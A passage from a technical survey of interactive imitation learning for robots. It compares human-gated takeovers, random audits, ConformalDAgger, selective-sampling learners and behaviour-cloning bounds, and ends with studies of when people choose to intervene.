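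### Random and selective takeovers

RLIF did better with selective takeovers than with random ones on all three tasks. Random penalties don't show which of the learner's actions were bad, yet RLIF still averaged 90.9 on hopper with them. This is probably because the penalties fell on the learner's steps and almost never on the expert's, and the initial demonstrations had none. Avoiding penalties then meant behaving more like the expert and the demonstrations, a form of imitation.

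HG-DAgger's results are less consistent. On walker, random takeovers nearly doubled its average score, from 36.8 to 67.4. On hopper they made little difference, and on pen they lowered the score from 54.0 to 37.7. The walker result might suggest that a selective gate picks the wrong states to label.

However, Luo and colleagues fixed training at 100 rounds of five runs each, rather than matching the number of labels. Under the random gate, the expert controlled 85% of steps, in stretches of 12 to 16 steps with only one or two learner steps between them. The paper doesn't report the share for selective HG-DAgger, but if it was 20%, the random gate supplied more than four times as many labels for runs of the same length. Those labels also resembled ordinary demonstrations with brief disturbances. More labels help when the expert is good, but labels from a bad expert can outweigh good initial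 data, which may be why random takeovers did worse on pen. On that task, the random and selective gates scored about the same with the best expert (74.3 and 73.5), but the random gate scored much lower with the middle one (29.3 against 60.0).

*Q-OIL* reports the opposite of the walker result. In simulation, HG-DAgger did relatively well under a selective gate based on action values. The random gate in that comparison opened on about 8% of steps, matching the rate at which people intervened. The selective gate's published precision and recall imply that it would have opened on about 33% of the steps in the human data, again roughly four times as often. In both cases, the gate that favoured HG-DAgger probably also gave it more labels. Neither experiment trained with the same number of expert labels under each gate, so neither can separate the effect of the labels' timing from that of their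 quantity.

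## ConformalDAgger and learners that ask for help: guarantees with partial labels

RLIF handles missing labels by learning from the takeovers. An imitation learner can also handle missing labels if the probability that each state was labeled is known. DAgger's guarantee concerns the average loss over all visited states, and a random sample of labels is enough to estimate that average.

### Weighting each label by its probability

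Suppose the learner visits n states and the expert labels state i with a known probability p_i above zero. Let o_i be 1 if the label arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated loss is

L̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i (o_i/p_i) · ℓ(s_i, π).

Since o_i equals p_i on average, o_i/p_i averages 1, so each state contributes its full loss on average and the estimate is unbiased. Statisticians call it the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) used it to train classifiers that request only some labels.

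With 1,000 states and p = 0.05, the expert supplies about 50 labels, each with a weight of 20. If the learner disagrees with the expert in 100 of the 1,000 states, its full loss is 0.1. About five of those disagreements receive a label, which gives an estimated loss of 5 × 20/1,000, also 0.1. But the number of labelled disagreements varies by chance, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.044. An estimate of 0.06 or 0.14 would not be unusual, whereas labelling every state would give exactly 0.1.

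Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the estimate converges for every policy in a finite class if every p_i is at least some fixed p_min > 0. For a given number of states, their error bound is proportional to 1/p_min.

The missing labels also slow learning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a learner receives labels at random for about k of n states, its bound on average regret is the same as the algorithm's bound after k fully labelled states. With 50 labels across 1,000 states, for example, the bound is the same as for 50 fully labelled states. For general losses, *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives total regret on the order of n/√k, so average regret is about 1/√k, or 0.14 for 50 labels, ignoring constants.

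### When the probability is zero

In human-gated training, p is 1 while the human is in control. If the human never labels states they approve of, p is 0 in those states and 1/p is undefined. No other weight helps, because the data are the same whether the learner agrees with the human in all of those states or in none. Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove a similar result for forecasting in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*. The data cannot show how often forecasts are wrong when the outcome is never observed, so any guarantee needs an assumption about why outcomes are missing.

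The loss estimate can also be wrong when the probability of a label is positive but misunderstood. Suppose the learner errs in 5 of 100 states that look alike, and the human takes over only in those five. The takeover rate is 5%, so each label gets a weight of 20, and the estimated loss is 5 × 20/100 = 1, while the true loss is 0.05. The weights are valid only if, among states with the same p, whether a label arrives is independent of whether the learner is wrong.

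### Random audits

Occasional random requests would meet both conditions. The following scheme is a derivation and has not been tested on robots. At each step the learner controls, the interface prompts the human with probability 0.05 to give the action they would take. These audit labels get a weight of 20, and takeover labels keep a weight of 1. If the human controls 50 of 1,000 steps, the audits add about 48 labels, and the weighted sum of losses estimates the total loss over all 1,000 states.

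In the two-choice counterexample by Spencer and colleagues, 5% audits would supply the missing label, "right at s0", after 20 runs on average.

Audits also improve the earlier bound for a learner acting alone. Its first term was ε/(1−γ), where the gate tolerance ε is hard to measure. By the performance difference lemma, that term can be replaced with

u/(1−γ) · (share of steps where the learner has control and disagrees with the expert).

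Audits estimate this share, and retraining can reduce it. If the share is 0.1%, u = 2 and γ = 0.99, the term is 0.2. Confirming such a low share takes many learner steps, since auditing 5% of them would catch only about one disagreement per 20,000 steps.

The bound's second term, with its squared horizon, remains, because audits label only the states of supervised runs.

People label badly when they are not in control, so the interface could instead hand them control for a short stretch at random moments. Only the first action of each stretch would count as an audit label, because the human chooses the path after that.

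The closest published guarantee is by Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the learner completes a run by itself and the expert labels one randomly chosen state from it. After M labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ uT · (ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ))/M,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and π̂ draws one of the trained policies at random before each run. With T = 100, u = 2, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, about 2,580 labels bring the gap down to 1. Each label requires a separate run, which is cheap in a simulator and expensive on a robot.

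The theorem assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that the class contains the expert's policy. Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated movement tasks with runs of 1,000 steps, using trained neural networks as experts. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning while using half as many labels. These experiments had no human gate.

### ConformalDAgger's intervals

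*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) applies the factor 1/p to the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. Its algorithm, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the learner proposes and adjusts the width so that the interval contains the expert's action a chosen fraction of the time. This approach is called online conformal prediction.

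Let q_t be the half-width at step t, η a step size and α the target miss rate. When a label arrives, err_t is 1 if the expert's action lies outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm sets

q_{t+1} = q_t + (η/p_t)(err_t − α).

Without a label, the width stays the same. Zhao and colleagues call this intermittent quantile tracking. With α = 0.1, η = 0.01 and p = 0.2, an observed miss widens the interval by 0.045 and an observed hit narrows it by 0.005, so the width settles where one label in ten is a miss. (The full algorithm tracks the two sides of the interval separately.)

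A label arrives if the human steps in, with probability p_h, or if the robot asks, with probability p_r. Treating the two as independent gives

p = p_h + p_r − p_h·p_r.

The robot is more likely to ask when its interval is wide. If p_h = 0.2 and p_r = 0.5, then p = 0.6. After each episode the learner retrains on the labelled states without the 1/p weights, so the training data over-represent states where its interval was wide.

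### What the coverage guarantee covers

For a constant step size, the guarantee is

|average miss rate − α| ≤ B/(ηn) + 1/(pn),

where n is the number of steps, B the largest possible prediction error and p the lowest label probability. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) derives a bound of the same form and notes that it vanishes over time only if feedback has a positive probability. With B = 1, η = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the bound is 15/n. After 100 steps, the limit for one attempt at the simulated task that Zhao and colleagues used, it allows a miss rate of 25% for a target of 10%. The algorithm also resets the intervals at the start of every episode. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is asymptotic while robot runs are short.

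They state the bound as if it held in every run, but their proof averages over the random arrival of labels. With B = 1, η = 1, p = 0.2 and n = 20, the bound is 0.3. But there is a 1.2% chance that no label arrives in those 20 steps, in which case an interval that starts too narrow could miss every time. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) correctly restates the guarantee as an average over label arrivals.

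The proof also assumes that, given the learner's input, whether a label arrives is independent of whether the interval missed. A supervisor who steps in *because* the robot is making a mistake violates this assumption.

Even perfect coverage does not limit policy regret. Suppose the expert steers 10 degrees left or right around an obstacle and the learner drives straight. An interval of ±11 degrees contains every expert action, yet the learner hits the obstacle every time.

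A performance bound also requires narrow intervals and recoverability. Suppose the learner acts alone for T steps, and on 90% of them the expert's action lies within w of the learner's. If each unit of deviation adds at most c to the loss, and any action adds at most u, the total added loss is at most T(cw + 0.1u). With T = 100 and u = 2, the 10% of steps outside that range can alone add up to 20. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proves a regret bound for labels that arrive with a fixed probability, but the bound covers the choice of prediction sets, not a robot's actions.

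### Experiments with an expert who changes their mind

Zhao and colleagues mainly tested whether ConformalDAgger detects a change in how the expert does the task. In simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to another goal partway through training. The simulated expert stepped in at random on 20% of steps. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps under expert control rose from about 20% to about 60% when the goal changed. With EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree and a classifier predicts a large error, the share stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was closer to the expert's new behaviour than EnsembleDAgger's.

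The methods performed about equally well when the expert did not change. They also performed similarly when the robot started from a new position, the test closest to the covariate shift that DAgger addresses.

In a test on a real robot arm, a person gave 50 demonstrations of wiping a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for more help after the switch. Zhao and colleagues judged by eye that its retrained policy made a more distinct zigzag than the policies from EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger, another method that asks for help.

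In this experiment, the interface chose when to collect the "human-gated" labels. It prompted the person at random with a probability of 20%, and they then controlled the arm for 16 steps. The experiment therefore partly tests random audits on a real robot, although the retraining did not weight the labels. It provides no evidence about how the intervals behave if people decide for themselves when to step in.

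### Learners that choose when to ask

A label probability p of zero is harmless if the missing label would provably make no difference. One algorithm by Beygelzimer and colleagues discards policies that fit the labels too badly, then sets p to the largest difference in loss that any possible label could produce between two remaining policies in the current state. If no label could produce a difference, p is zero and the convergence proof still holds.

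*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier of this kind. It assumes that the inputs with the same correct label form a convex region, so any point between two examples of a label must have that label too. Suppose an expert says "brake" at distances of 5 and 12 metres and "keep going" at 30 and 60. The classifier then answers by itself from 5 to 12 and from 30 to 60 metres, and asks everywhere else. The answers it gives by itself are always correct under this assumption. Its regret grows only as a power of log n, but this requires independent inputs from a fixed distribution, whereas a robot's actions influence what it sees next.

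*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to imitation. The learner fits a model of the expert and considers every model compatible with the labels so far. With two actions, a model's score runs from −1 to 1, where the sign gives the preferred action and the size gives the margin, or confidence. If the learner's score is 0.4 and every compatible model is within 0.3 of it, all the scores lie between 0.1 and 0.7, so the models agree on the action and the learner doesn't ask the expert for a label. If the models could differ from the learner's score by 0.5, their scores could be as low as −0.1, so it asks.

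The proof shows that, with high probability, the expert's true model is always among the compatible models. The learner therefore picks the action that the expert's model prefers whenever it doesn't ask. (The printed proof sketch swaps the signs for "equal" and "unequal" at this step.) All the regret comes from states where the learner asks, and the labels from those states limit how often it can be wrong.

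Over any number of runs of T steps, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

- total regret: T·N_m + T² ln|F|/m²
- total questions: T·N_m + E·T² ln|F|/m².

Here |F| is the number of models in the class for each time step. N_m counts the steps, over all runs, at which a noiseless expert would pass through a state with a margin of m or less. The bounds hold for the m that makes them tightest. E is the eluder dimension, which measures how many states in a sequence can have labels that a learner couldn't predict from the labels of earlier ones. For linear models it is roughly the number of parameters.

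If every margin on the expert's path exceeds 0.5, T = 100 and |F| = 1,000, the total regret is about 276,000, however many runs there are. The average per run so falls below 1 after about 276,000 runs, and the learner eventually stops asking questions. Some dependence on a complexity measure like E is unavoidable. For classification, Sekhari and colleagues construct a class for which any algorithm that asks fewer than √n questions over n rounds has regret of at least √n in some case.

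These bounds allow a noisy expert, which DAgger's analysis does not. The expert needs to be confident only in situations their own actions lead to, so a driver may be unsure in emergencies that the learner causes. But the learner must be given a class of models that contains the expert's. In an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm matched methods that query the expert at every step, with far fewer queries. The experiment doesn't show how well robot-gated methods perform on harder tasks.

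### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Plaut and colleagues study problems where one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, which is where DAgger's bound is weakest. Their learner has a single run of n steps with no resets, and its regret is the difference between its total reward and the total its mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

At each step, the learner asks the mentor for a label with probability k/n, which teaches it the mentor's policy. The proof weights each of these random labels by n/k, as in the audit scheme. The learner also asks when the current state is unfamiliar for the action it is about to take. A state counts as unfamiliar if it is too far from every earlier state where the learner asked for this second reason and the mentor recommended that action. The learner gets the answer before acting, so it doesn't have to try a dangerous action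 to find out that it is dangerous.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow as

n^((2d+1)/(2d+2)),

ignoring logarithmic and other factors, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. Both therefore shrink to zero as a share of n, but slowly when d is large. After a million steps, this expression is about 32,000 for d = 1, or 3% of the steps. For d = 7, the number of inputs in the 2018 driving experiment by Kelly and colleagues, it is about 420,000, or 42%.

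The theorem assumes that the mentor's advice carries over to nearby states, with an error proportional to the distance. The policy class must contain the mentor's policy and not be too complex, and the learner must measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they compare measuring distances perfectly to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist.

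### Two kinds of silence

When one of these learners doesn't ask for help, it is following a rule that can be analyzed in the proof. Sekhari and colleagues' learner acts without asking only when every compatible model ranks the same action highest, and Plaut and colleagues' learner, apart from its random questions, does so only when the mentor recommended the same action nearby.

When a human doesn't take over, the data don't record whether they approved of the learner's action, tolerated it, or weren't paying attention. A proof therefore has to assume something about the human, such as a gate tolerance.

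A learner's certainty also depends on assumptions, and the human can notice when they fail. In the earlier example of a car that cannot sense the speed of the vehicle ahead, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm would treat the expert's five emergency stops in 100 encounters as noise, assign high confidence to continuing, and stop requesting labels. Its theorem would still hold, because the theorem compares the learner with a policy that always continues in this situation. Only someone who can see that the vehicle ahead is stopped would know to take over.

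## Behaviour cloning reconsidered: how much DAgger's guarantee is worth

If human gating forfeits DAgger's guarantee, the loss is only as large as DAgger's advantage over having the same person demonstrate the task more often and cloning the result. The classical bounds, T²ε for cloning and uTε for DAgger, make cloning look far worse on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that much of this gap comes from how the classical analysis counts errors.

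### Counting runs instead of steps

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the policy class Π contains the expert's policy, and the learner has n complete demonstrations. Let R be the largest total reward a run can earn. R is T if every step earns up to 1, and it is 1 if a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The classical argument bounds the average error per step by about ln|Π|/n. Longer runs contain more labels but don't tighten this bound, because the steps within a run depend on each other. The argument then multiplies the bound by T and by R, which gives T² ln|Π|/n when R = T.

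Foster and colleagues instead bound p, the probability that learner and expert disagree *anywhere* in a run. A policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a fraction p of the expert's runs fits n demonstrations perfectly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π that fits them all has p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n. With 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, about 990 demonstrations bring this bound down to 1%, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

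Covariate shift does not change p, even though p describes runs that the expert controls. A run under the learner is identical to one under the expert until their first disagreement, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whoever is in control. The learner therefore loses at most R·p, which is 1 unit out of 100 in the example.

The T² bound is still true. If ε is the error per step, p is at most Tε, and R·p is at most T²ε. The worst case arises when errors are spread thinly over many runs, but a policy with such errors is unlikely to fit all the demonstrations. For example, an error rate of 0.001 per step affects 9.5% of 100-step runs, and a policy with that rate has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of fitting 100 demonstrations without a mismatch. A policy with a high error rate per step is likely to fit them all only if its errors are concentrated in a few runs, and then it fails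 only in those runs. The classical analysis assumed errors that are both hard to detect and spread over many runs, a combination that is very unlikely in a policy that fits all the demonstrations.

### Logarithmic loss

Neural networks rarely fit their data perfectly, and people rarely act the same way twice. Foster and colleagues therefore train with logarithmic loss, which is already standard in practice. The learner gives a probability to every action and pays ln(1/π(a|s)) for the action a that the expert took. That is 0.01 if it gave the action a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Added up over a run, these losses measure how probable the policy makes the whole run, so training fits the distribution of runs and not of single steps. For an expert who always acts the same way, the resulting bound is

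J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

which again does not contain T except through R.

Foster and colleagues also present logarithmic loss as more robust to imperfect training. If training leaves a mismatch rate of ε_opt per step, ordinary cloning can lose RTε_opt, while cloning with logarithmic loss loses only on the order of R·ε_opt more. But the second ε_opt is the excess loss over a whole run rather than a per-step rate, so an excess of ε_opt at every step adds up to Tε_opt.

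### Where the horizon comes back

The bound depends on ln|Π|, which can grow with the length of the task. If the learner uses a separate policy for every step, with k candidates for each, ln|Π| is T ln k. The table gives the bounds for R = T, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The numbers are the coefficients of ln k/n for T = 100 and u = 2.

| Policy class | Cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
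| One policy for all steps, k candidates | T ln k/n (100) | uT ln k/n (200) |
| A separate policy for each step, k candidates each | T² ln k/n (10,000) | uT ln k/n (200) |

DAgger's theoretical advantage is in the second row, but almost all robot policies belong in the first because they use the same network weights at every step. DAgger's larger number in the first row means only that the known bound is no better, not that interaction does harm.

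The bound also depends on the horizon again if the expert is inconsistent. It then gains a term of about √(σ² ln|Π|/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the return. σ² can be as large as R². With R = T = 100, 1,000 policies and 1,000 demonstrations, this term is then 8.3, ignoring constants. If no single action gains or loses more than 2 compared with the expert's average choice, σ² is at most 400 and the term falls to 1.7.

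Finally, the policy class may not contain the expert's policy. If the best policy in the class errs on a fraction ε of steps, cloning can lose RTε, as in the original theorem. This routinely happens when the human sees more than the robot.

Foster and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on a simulated walker and the video game *BeamRider*, with runs of 50 to 500 steps and rewards scaled to stay comparable. The gap to the expert did not grow noticeably with the length of the run in these two tasks, but it did in a bracket-matching task and, slightly, in a driving game. They attribute this growth to longer tasks needing more complex policies. The experts were neural networks with the same architecture as the learners, so the learner's policy class was certain to contain the expert, which is not guaranteed when a person teaches a robot.

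### What interaction can and cannot buy

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their bound for every policy class, even if the expert labels every state, mistakes are easy to correct and the learner knows the dynamics. A problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies is enough to force a loss on the order of T/n.

For example, suppose one run in n starts in a rare state and stays there for all T steps, and each wrong action there adds 1 to the loss. After n runs, there is a 37% chance that the rare state has never come up. The learner then has to guess what to do there, and half the time it guesses wrong and loses T in one run out of n. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.18·T/n. DAgger does no better than cloning here, and neither would a human gate, because nothing the learner does makes the rare state more likely.

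For particular policy classes, interaction can still help a great deal. In one two-step task, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the second is easy to learn and can make up for a bad first one. Cloning has to learn the pattern, so it needs more demonstrations as the pattern gets more complex. DAgger learns the second step in a handful of runs without learning the pattern. A human who took over after a bad first action would supply the same labels, so gating could keep this benefit.

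A second construction gives the learner the expert's estimate of how bad each action would be, as in AggreVaTe. This can help a lot, but only if the learner receives the estimates in states it reached itself. A takeover prompted by a bad action is a crude signal of the same kind, and HG-DAgger discards it.

### Paying per label

Counting runs treats a 100-step demonstration, which contains 100 labels, as equal to a run in which the human takes over for five steps and provides only five. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. A label from a demonstration takes one unit of annotation effort, and a label that the learner requests takes C units, where C is at least 1.

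M requested labels then cost as much as CM/T demonstrations, for which the bound by Foster and colleagues gives cloning a gap of about RT ln|Π|/(CM). STAGGER, which requests one random label per run, has a gap of about uT ln|Π|/M, so its guarantee is better if C is well below R/u. With R = T = 100 and u = 2, the two guarantees break even at C = 50, the same ratio that separated the two classical bounds. DAgger therefore regains its advantage when cost is counted in labels, but the advantage still depends on recoverability. At the edge of a cliff, where u is close to R, a requested label is worth no more than an ordinary one.

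STAGGER keeps a weight for every candidate policy. After each label, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate assigned to the expert's action. If the candidates are deterministic, this eliminates every one that contradicts the label, and the learner draws its next actions from those that remain. Asking for only one label per run lets each label influence the choice of the next state. If the expert labelled whole runs, the learner would receive labels in batches, and the delay would introduce an extra factor of T in Li and Zhang's analysis.

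Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first deletes every candidate policy that contradicts a set of ordinary demonstrations and then continues as STAGGER. Its bound is the smaller of two terms, one for the demonstrations and one for the requested labels. They describe the result as not much worse than using either source alone. But for a policy shared across steps, the demonstration term can be up to T times weaker than behaviour cloning's bound, because the proof also covers policies that combine different candidates at different steps. Li and Zhang conjecture that a sharper proof would remove this factor.

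They also construct a problem in which combining the sources is far better than using either alone. The expert drives along a cliff edge and sometimes moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the edge is fatal, while a wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits. A cloned policy gets stuck in the rest area because no demonstration shows how to leave it. STAGGER on its own keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and needs very few labels to learn to leave the rest area. In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100-step runs, WARM-STAGGER clearly beat both alternatives when it started from 800 demonstration labels (eight runs).

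HG-DAgger is also a hybrid method, and it would probably solve this problem, since a human who saw the robot stuck in the rest area would take over and drive out, providing the missing label. In the two-choice counterexample by Spencer and colleagues, however, the missing label is needed one step before the trouble is visible.

Li and Zhang also compared the methods on the four movement tasks from their STAGGER experiments, giving each method the same total budget. At C = 1, WARM-STAGGER was competitive with STAGGER and beat it on one task. At C = 2, it did best on all four if the share of demonstrations was well chosen. The budgets were only 400 labels for two tasks and 1,200 for the others. A full run had 1,000 steps, so at C = 1 cloning was trained on less than half a demonstration for two tasks and little more than one for the others. Neighbouring states in a run are much alike, so this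 setting favours any method that picks states from many runs. The tasks also have continuous actions, which the theorems don't cover.

### The price of a takeover

Effort per label is the natural measure for interventions, because the human's work varies with how much of each run they control. Li and Zhang leave the effort of takeovers for future work, but note that a short stretch of corrections may take less effort than separate requests for the same states. But the human also has to watch the rest of the run. If watching is as tiring as driving and takeovers fill 5% of steps, each label takes 20 steps of attention, so C is 20, still below the break-even value of 50. Once the learner has improved and takeovers fill only 1% of steps, C is 100, and collecting more demonstrations would be a better use of the human's effort.

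This calculation relies on STAGGER's guarantee, which doesn't cover human-gated training. The theorem requires states drawn at random from the learner's own run, and a human doesn't choose at random. In the two-choice counterexample, the learner that always goes left visits two states per run. STAGGER picks the first state, s0, half the time, so it gets the label "right at s0" after two requests on average, whereas the human gate never supplies that label. In *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang distinguish their work from human-gated methods because those methods aim mainly at safety during training.

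### Continuous actions

All these bounds depend on the chance that learner and expert take exactly the same action. A learner almost never exactly reproduces a real-valued action such as a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with limited slope. A learner can fit such a function to within about 1/n from n noise-free samples, but the fit may still be slightly wrong almost everywhere. Then p is 1, and the bound R·p does not rule out total failure.

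The robot's extra cost depends instead on whether small deviations fade or grow. Control theorists call a system stable if the effect of a disturbance shrinks by some factor ρ < 1 at every step. If the robot is stable under the *learner's* control, its extra cost is at most a constant times the learner's total error on the expert's runs, and the constant does not depend on T. But checking for this stability requires knowing the dynamics.

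A one-dimensional example in the paper shows the difficulty. Suppose the robot's next position is either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a, where x is its current position and a the action, and the learner doesn't know which. The expert keeps the robot at 0, so the demonstrations contain only zeros. A small error by the learner then moves the robot to x = 0.01. The response a = −1.1x removes the deviation in the first system but multiplies it by −2.2 in the second. Whatever multiple of x the learner chooses, the deviation grows by at least 10% per step in one of the two systems. At 10% per step, it is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

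This robot is unstable if left alone, but the paper's main theorem covers robots that are stable both when left alone and under the expert's control. Doing nothing would be safe for such a robot but would contradict the demonstrations, and a smooth policy that matches them destabilises one of the possible systems. The theorem applies to smooth policies that depend only on the current state and add the same noise everywhere. Their error in use can be on the order of 1.05ᵀ times the training error, or about 130 times for T = 100, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can bend. In a simulation of this construction, the cloned policy got worse in use while its validation loss was still falling, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

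If the robot may be unstable when left alone, the factor rises to 2ᵀ, until the error reaches a fixed ceiling. This holds for *any* policy and any training method that uses only the expert's demonstrations, provided the state has enough dimensions. But these are worst cases. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the simulated walker also has continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the run.

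### Stability, noise and finer data

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices prevent errors from growing exponentially. One is action chunking, in which the learner predicts several actions from one state and carries them all out before observing again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual rationale that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zhang and colleagues instead explain that a stable robot settles during the chunk, before the learner can react wrongly to a small deviation. With long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant times the training error, for any T. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller tracks the commanded position. On a simulated runner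 without such a controller, chunking performed very badly.

The other practice works for unstable robots too. During some demonstrations, the system adds random noise to the expert's commands but records the commands the expert intended. The noise makes the robot wobble, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. Because a learner's mistakes also enter through the commands, the noise pushes the robot in the same directions as those mistakes would, and furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest. Under this scheme, squared error grows at most in proportion to T. The theorem requires smooth dynamics and policies, and an expert whose own control is stable. Some demonstrations must be free of noise, because noisy runs drift from the normal path.

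Noise injection performed about as well as DAgger on the simulated runner. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse, because poor policies produced poor runs for the expert to label. Collecting noisy demonstrations doesn't require running a learner, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction would add. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, even without deliberate noise, cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's own runs are already varied enough.

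Rounding actions to a finite set of values makes logarithmic loss usable again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the rounding error grows only polynomially with T if the dynamics are stable and the policy chooses similar actions in nearby states. Without the second condition, rounding that looks accurate on the expert's data can still lead to large losses in performance.

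### Do human corrections supply the missing data?

Like noisy demonstrations, takeovers show recoveries, record the actions the expert intends and supplement clean demonstrations. They also tend to happen in the directions where mistakes grow, because the learner's own mistakes push the robot off course. In the one-dimensional example, the human's response in a single takeover at x = 0.5 shows which system the robot is in. The 2ᵀ result doesn't rule this out, since it applies only to learners that receive nothing beyond the original demonstrations.

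But the analysis of noise injection requires the learner to be accurate close to the expert's path. At a small distance r from the path, the learner's action may be wrong by at most c·r, where c is a constant that is smaller for less stable systems. In HG-DAgger, the human starts labelling only at the takeover. If a deviation starts at 1 centimetre and grows by 5% per step, it takes about 94 steps to reach a takeover point at 1 metre, and the human labels none of those steps. A late reaction, as in the model by Zhu and colleagues, puts the first label even further from the path.

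A distant label can replace the missing ones only if the expert's response is nearly proportional to the deviation. If the slope of this response changes by at most κ per metre, a label at distance r determines the slope at the path to within κr/2. The theorem's condition requires this error to be less than c, so in one dimension the human has to take over within 2c/κ of the path. With c = 0.1 and κ = 1, that is 20 centimetres. The human provides closer labels while driving back but, as in the earlier lane example, only for a robot that is already heading back to the path.

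Some newer interfaces let the human nudge the robot while its policy keeps running, and use force feedback to convey what the policy is doing. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), this keeps the corrections near the states the policy visits, but the expert still has to match the policy. Small, early nudges come closer to the theorem's condition than full takeovers do.

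## How people time their interventions

Whether a learner gets the labels it needs from takeovers depends on when people take over, and every guarantee for gated training makes an assumption about that timing. HG-DAgger's gate g(s) depends only on the current state. The value-based gates in the shared-control and RLIF theorems trigger a takeover when the value of the learner's action falls too far below that of the alternative. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) treats the absence of an intervention as approval. The simulated experts in earlier experiments mostly followed such rules, but several recent studies recorded how people actually intervene.

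### Takeovers follow lost progress

In *Q-OIL*, eight people who already knew how to teleoperate robots supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks and took over with a 3D mouse. The learner used reinforcement learning. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of them.

The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function, V*, to judge each moment afterwards. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so a state from which the reference policy needs n more steps to succeed has a value of about γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from success has a value of about 0.61.

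The learner's actions were about as good at takeovers as at other times, compared with the reference policy's choice in the same state. This suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. Before takeovers, though, the value had stopped rising or had fallen over the preceding steps. This held for all eight participants.

The researchers turned the finding into a model of timing. The simulated human takes over with one probability if

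V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ

and with another probability otherwise. They fitted one pair of values to all the people and tasks, k = 9 and δ = −0.158. The paper describes takeovers as a response to stalled progress, but a negative threshold means that the fitted gate responds to *lost* progress. A robot 50 steps from success would have to fall back to about 80 within nine steps, for example by dropping the object.

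On held-out data, the model caught 61% of the takeovers, and 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A gate based on the value of the current action caught 45%, with 11% of its alarms correct. Random guessing at the rate humans intervened scored 8% on both measures. So progress predicts takeovers better than single actions do, but more than four in five alarms were false. The result may also be partly circular. According to the paper, participants intervened when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, and they may have been instructed to do so.

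Researchers would mainly use such a model to compare algorithms without recruiting people. In a test of this use, four people supervised six algorithms on two of the tasks. Simulations with the progress-based gate ranked the algorithms by final success rate in the same order as the human runs, a Spearman rank correlation of 1.0. Gates based on action values or chance matched the human ranking less closely. There are 720 ways to order six algorithms, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But two of the six were versions of the paper's own method, and the simulated success rates could still differ from the human ones even though the order matched. With only four people, two algorithms with similar success rates could easily have swapped places, which would have lowered the correlation to 0.94.

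### Does the gate need a memory?

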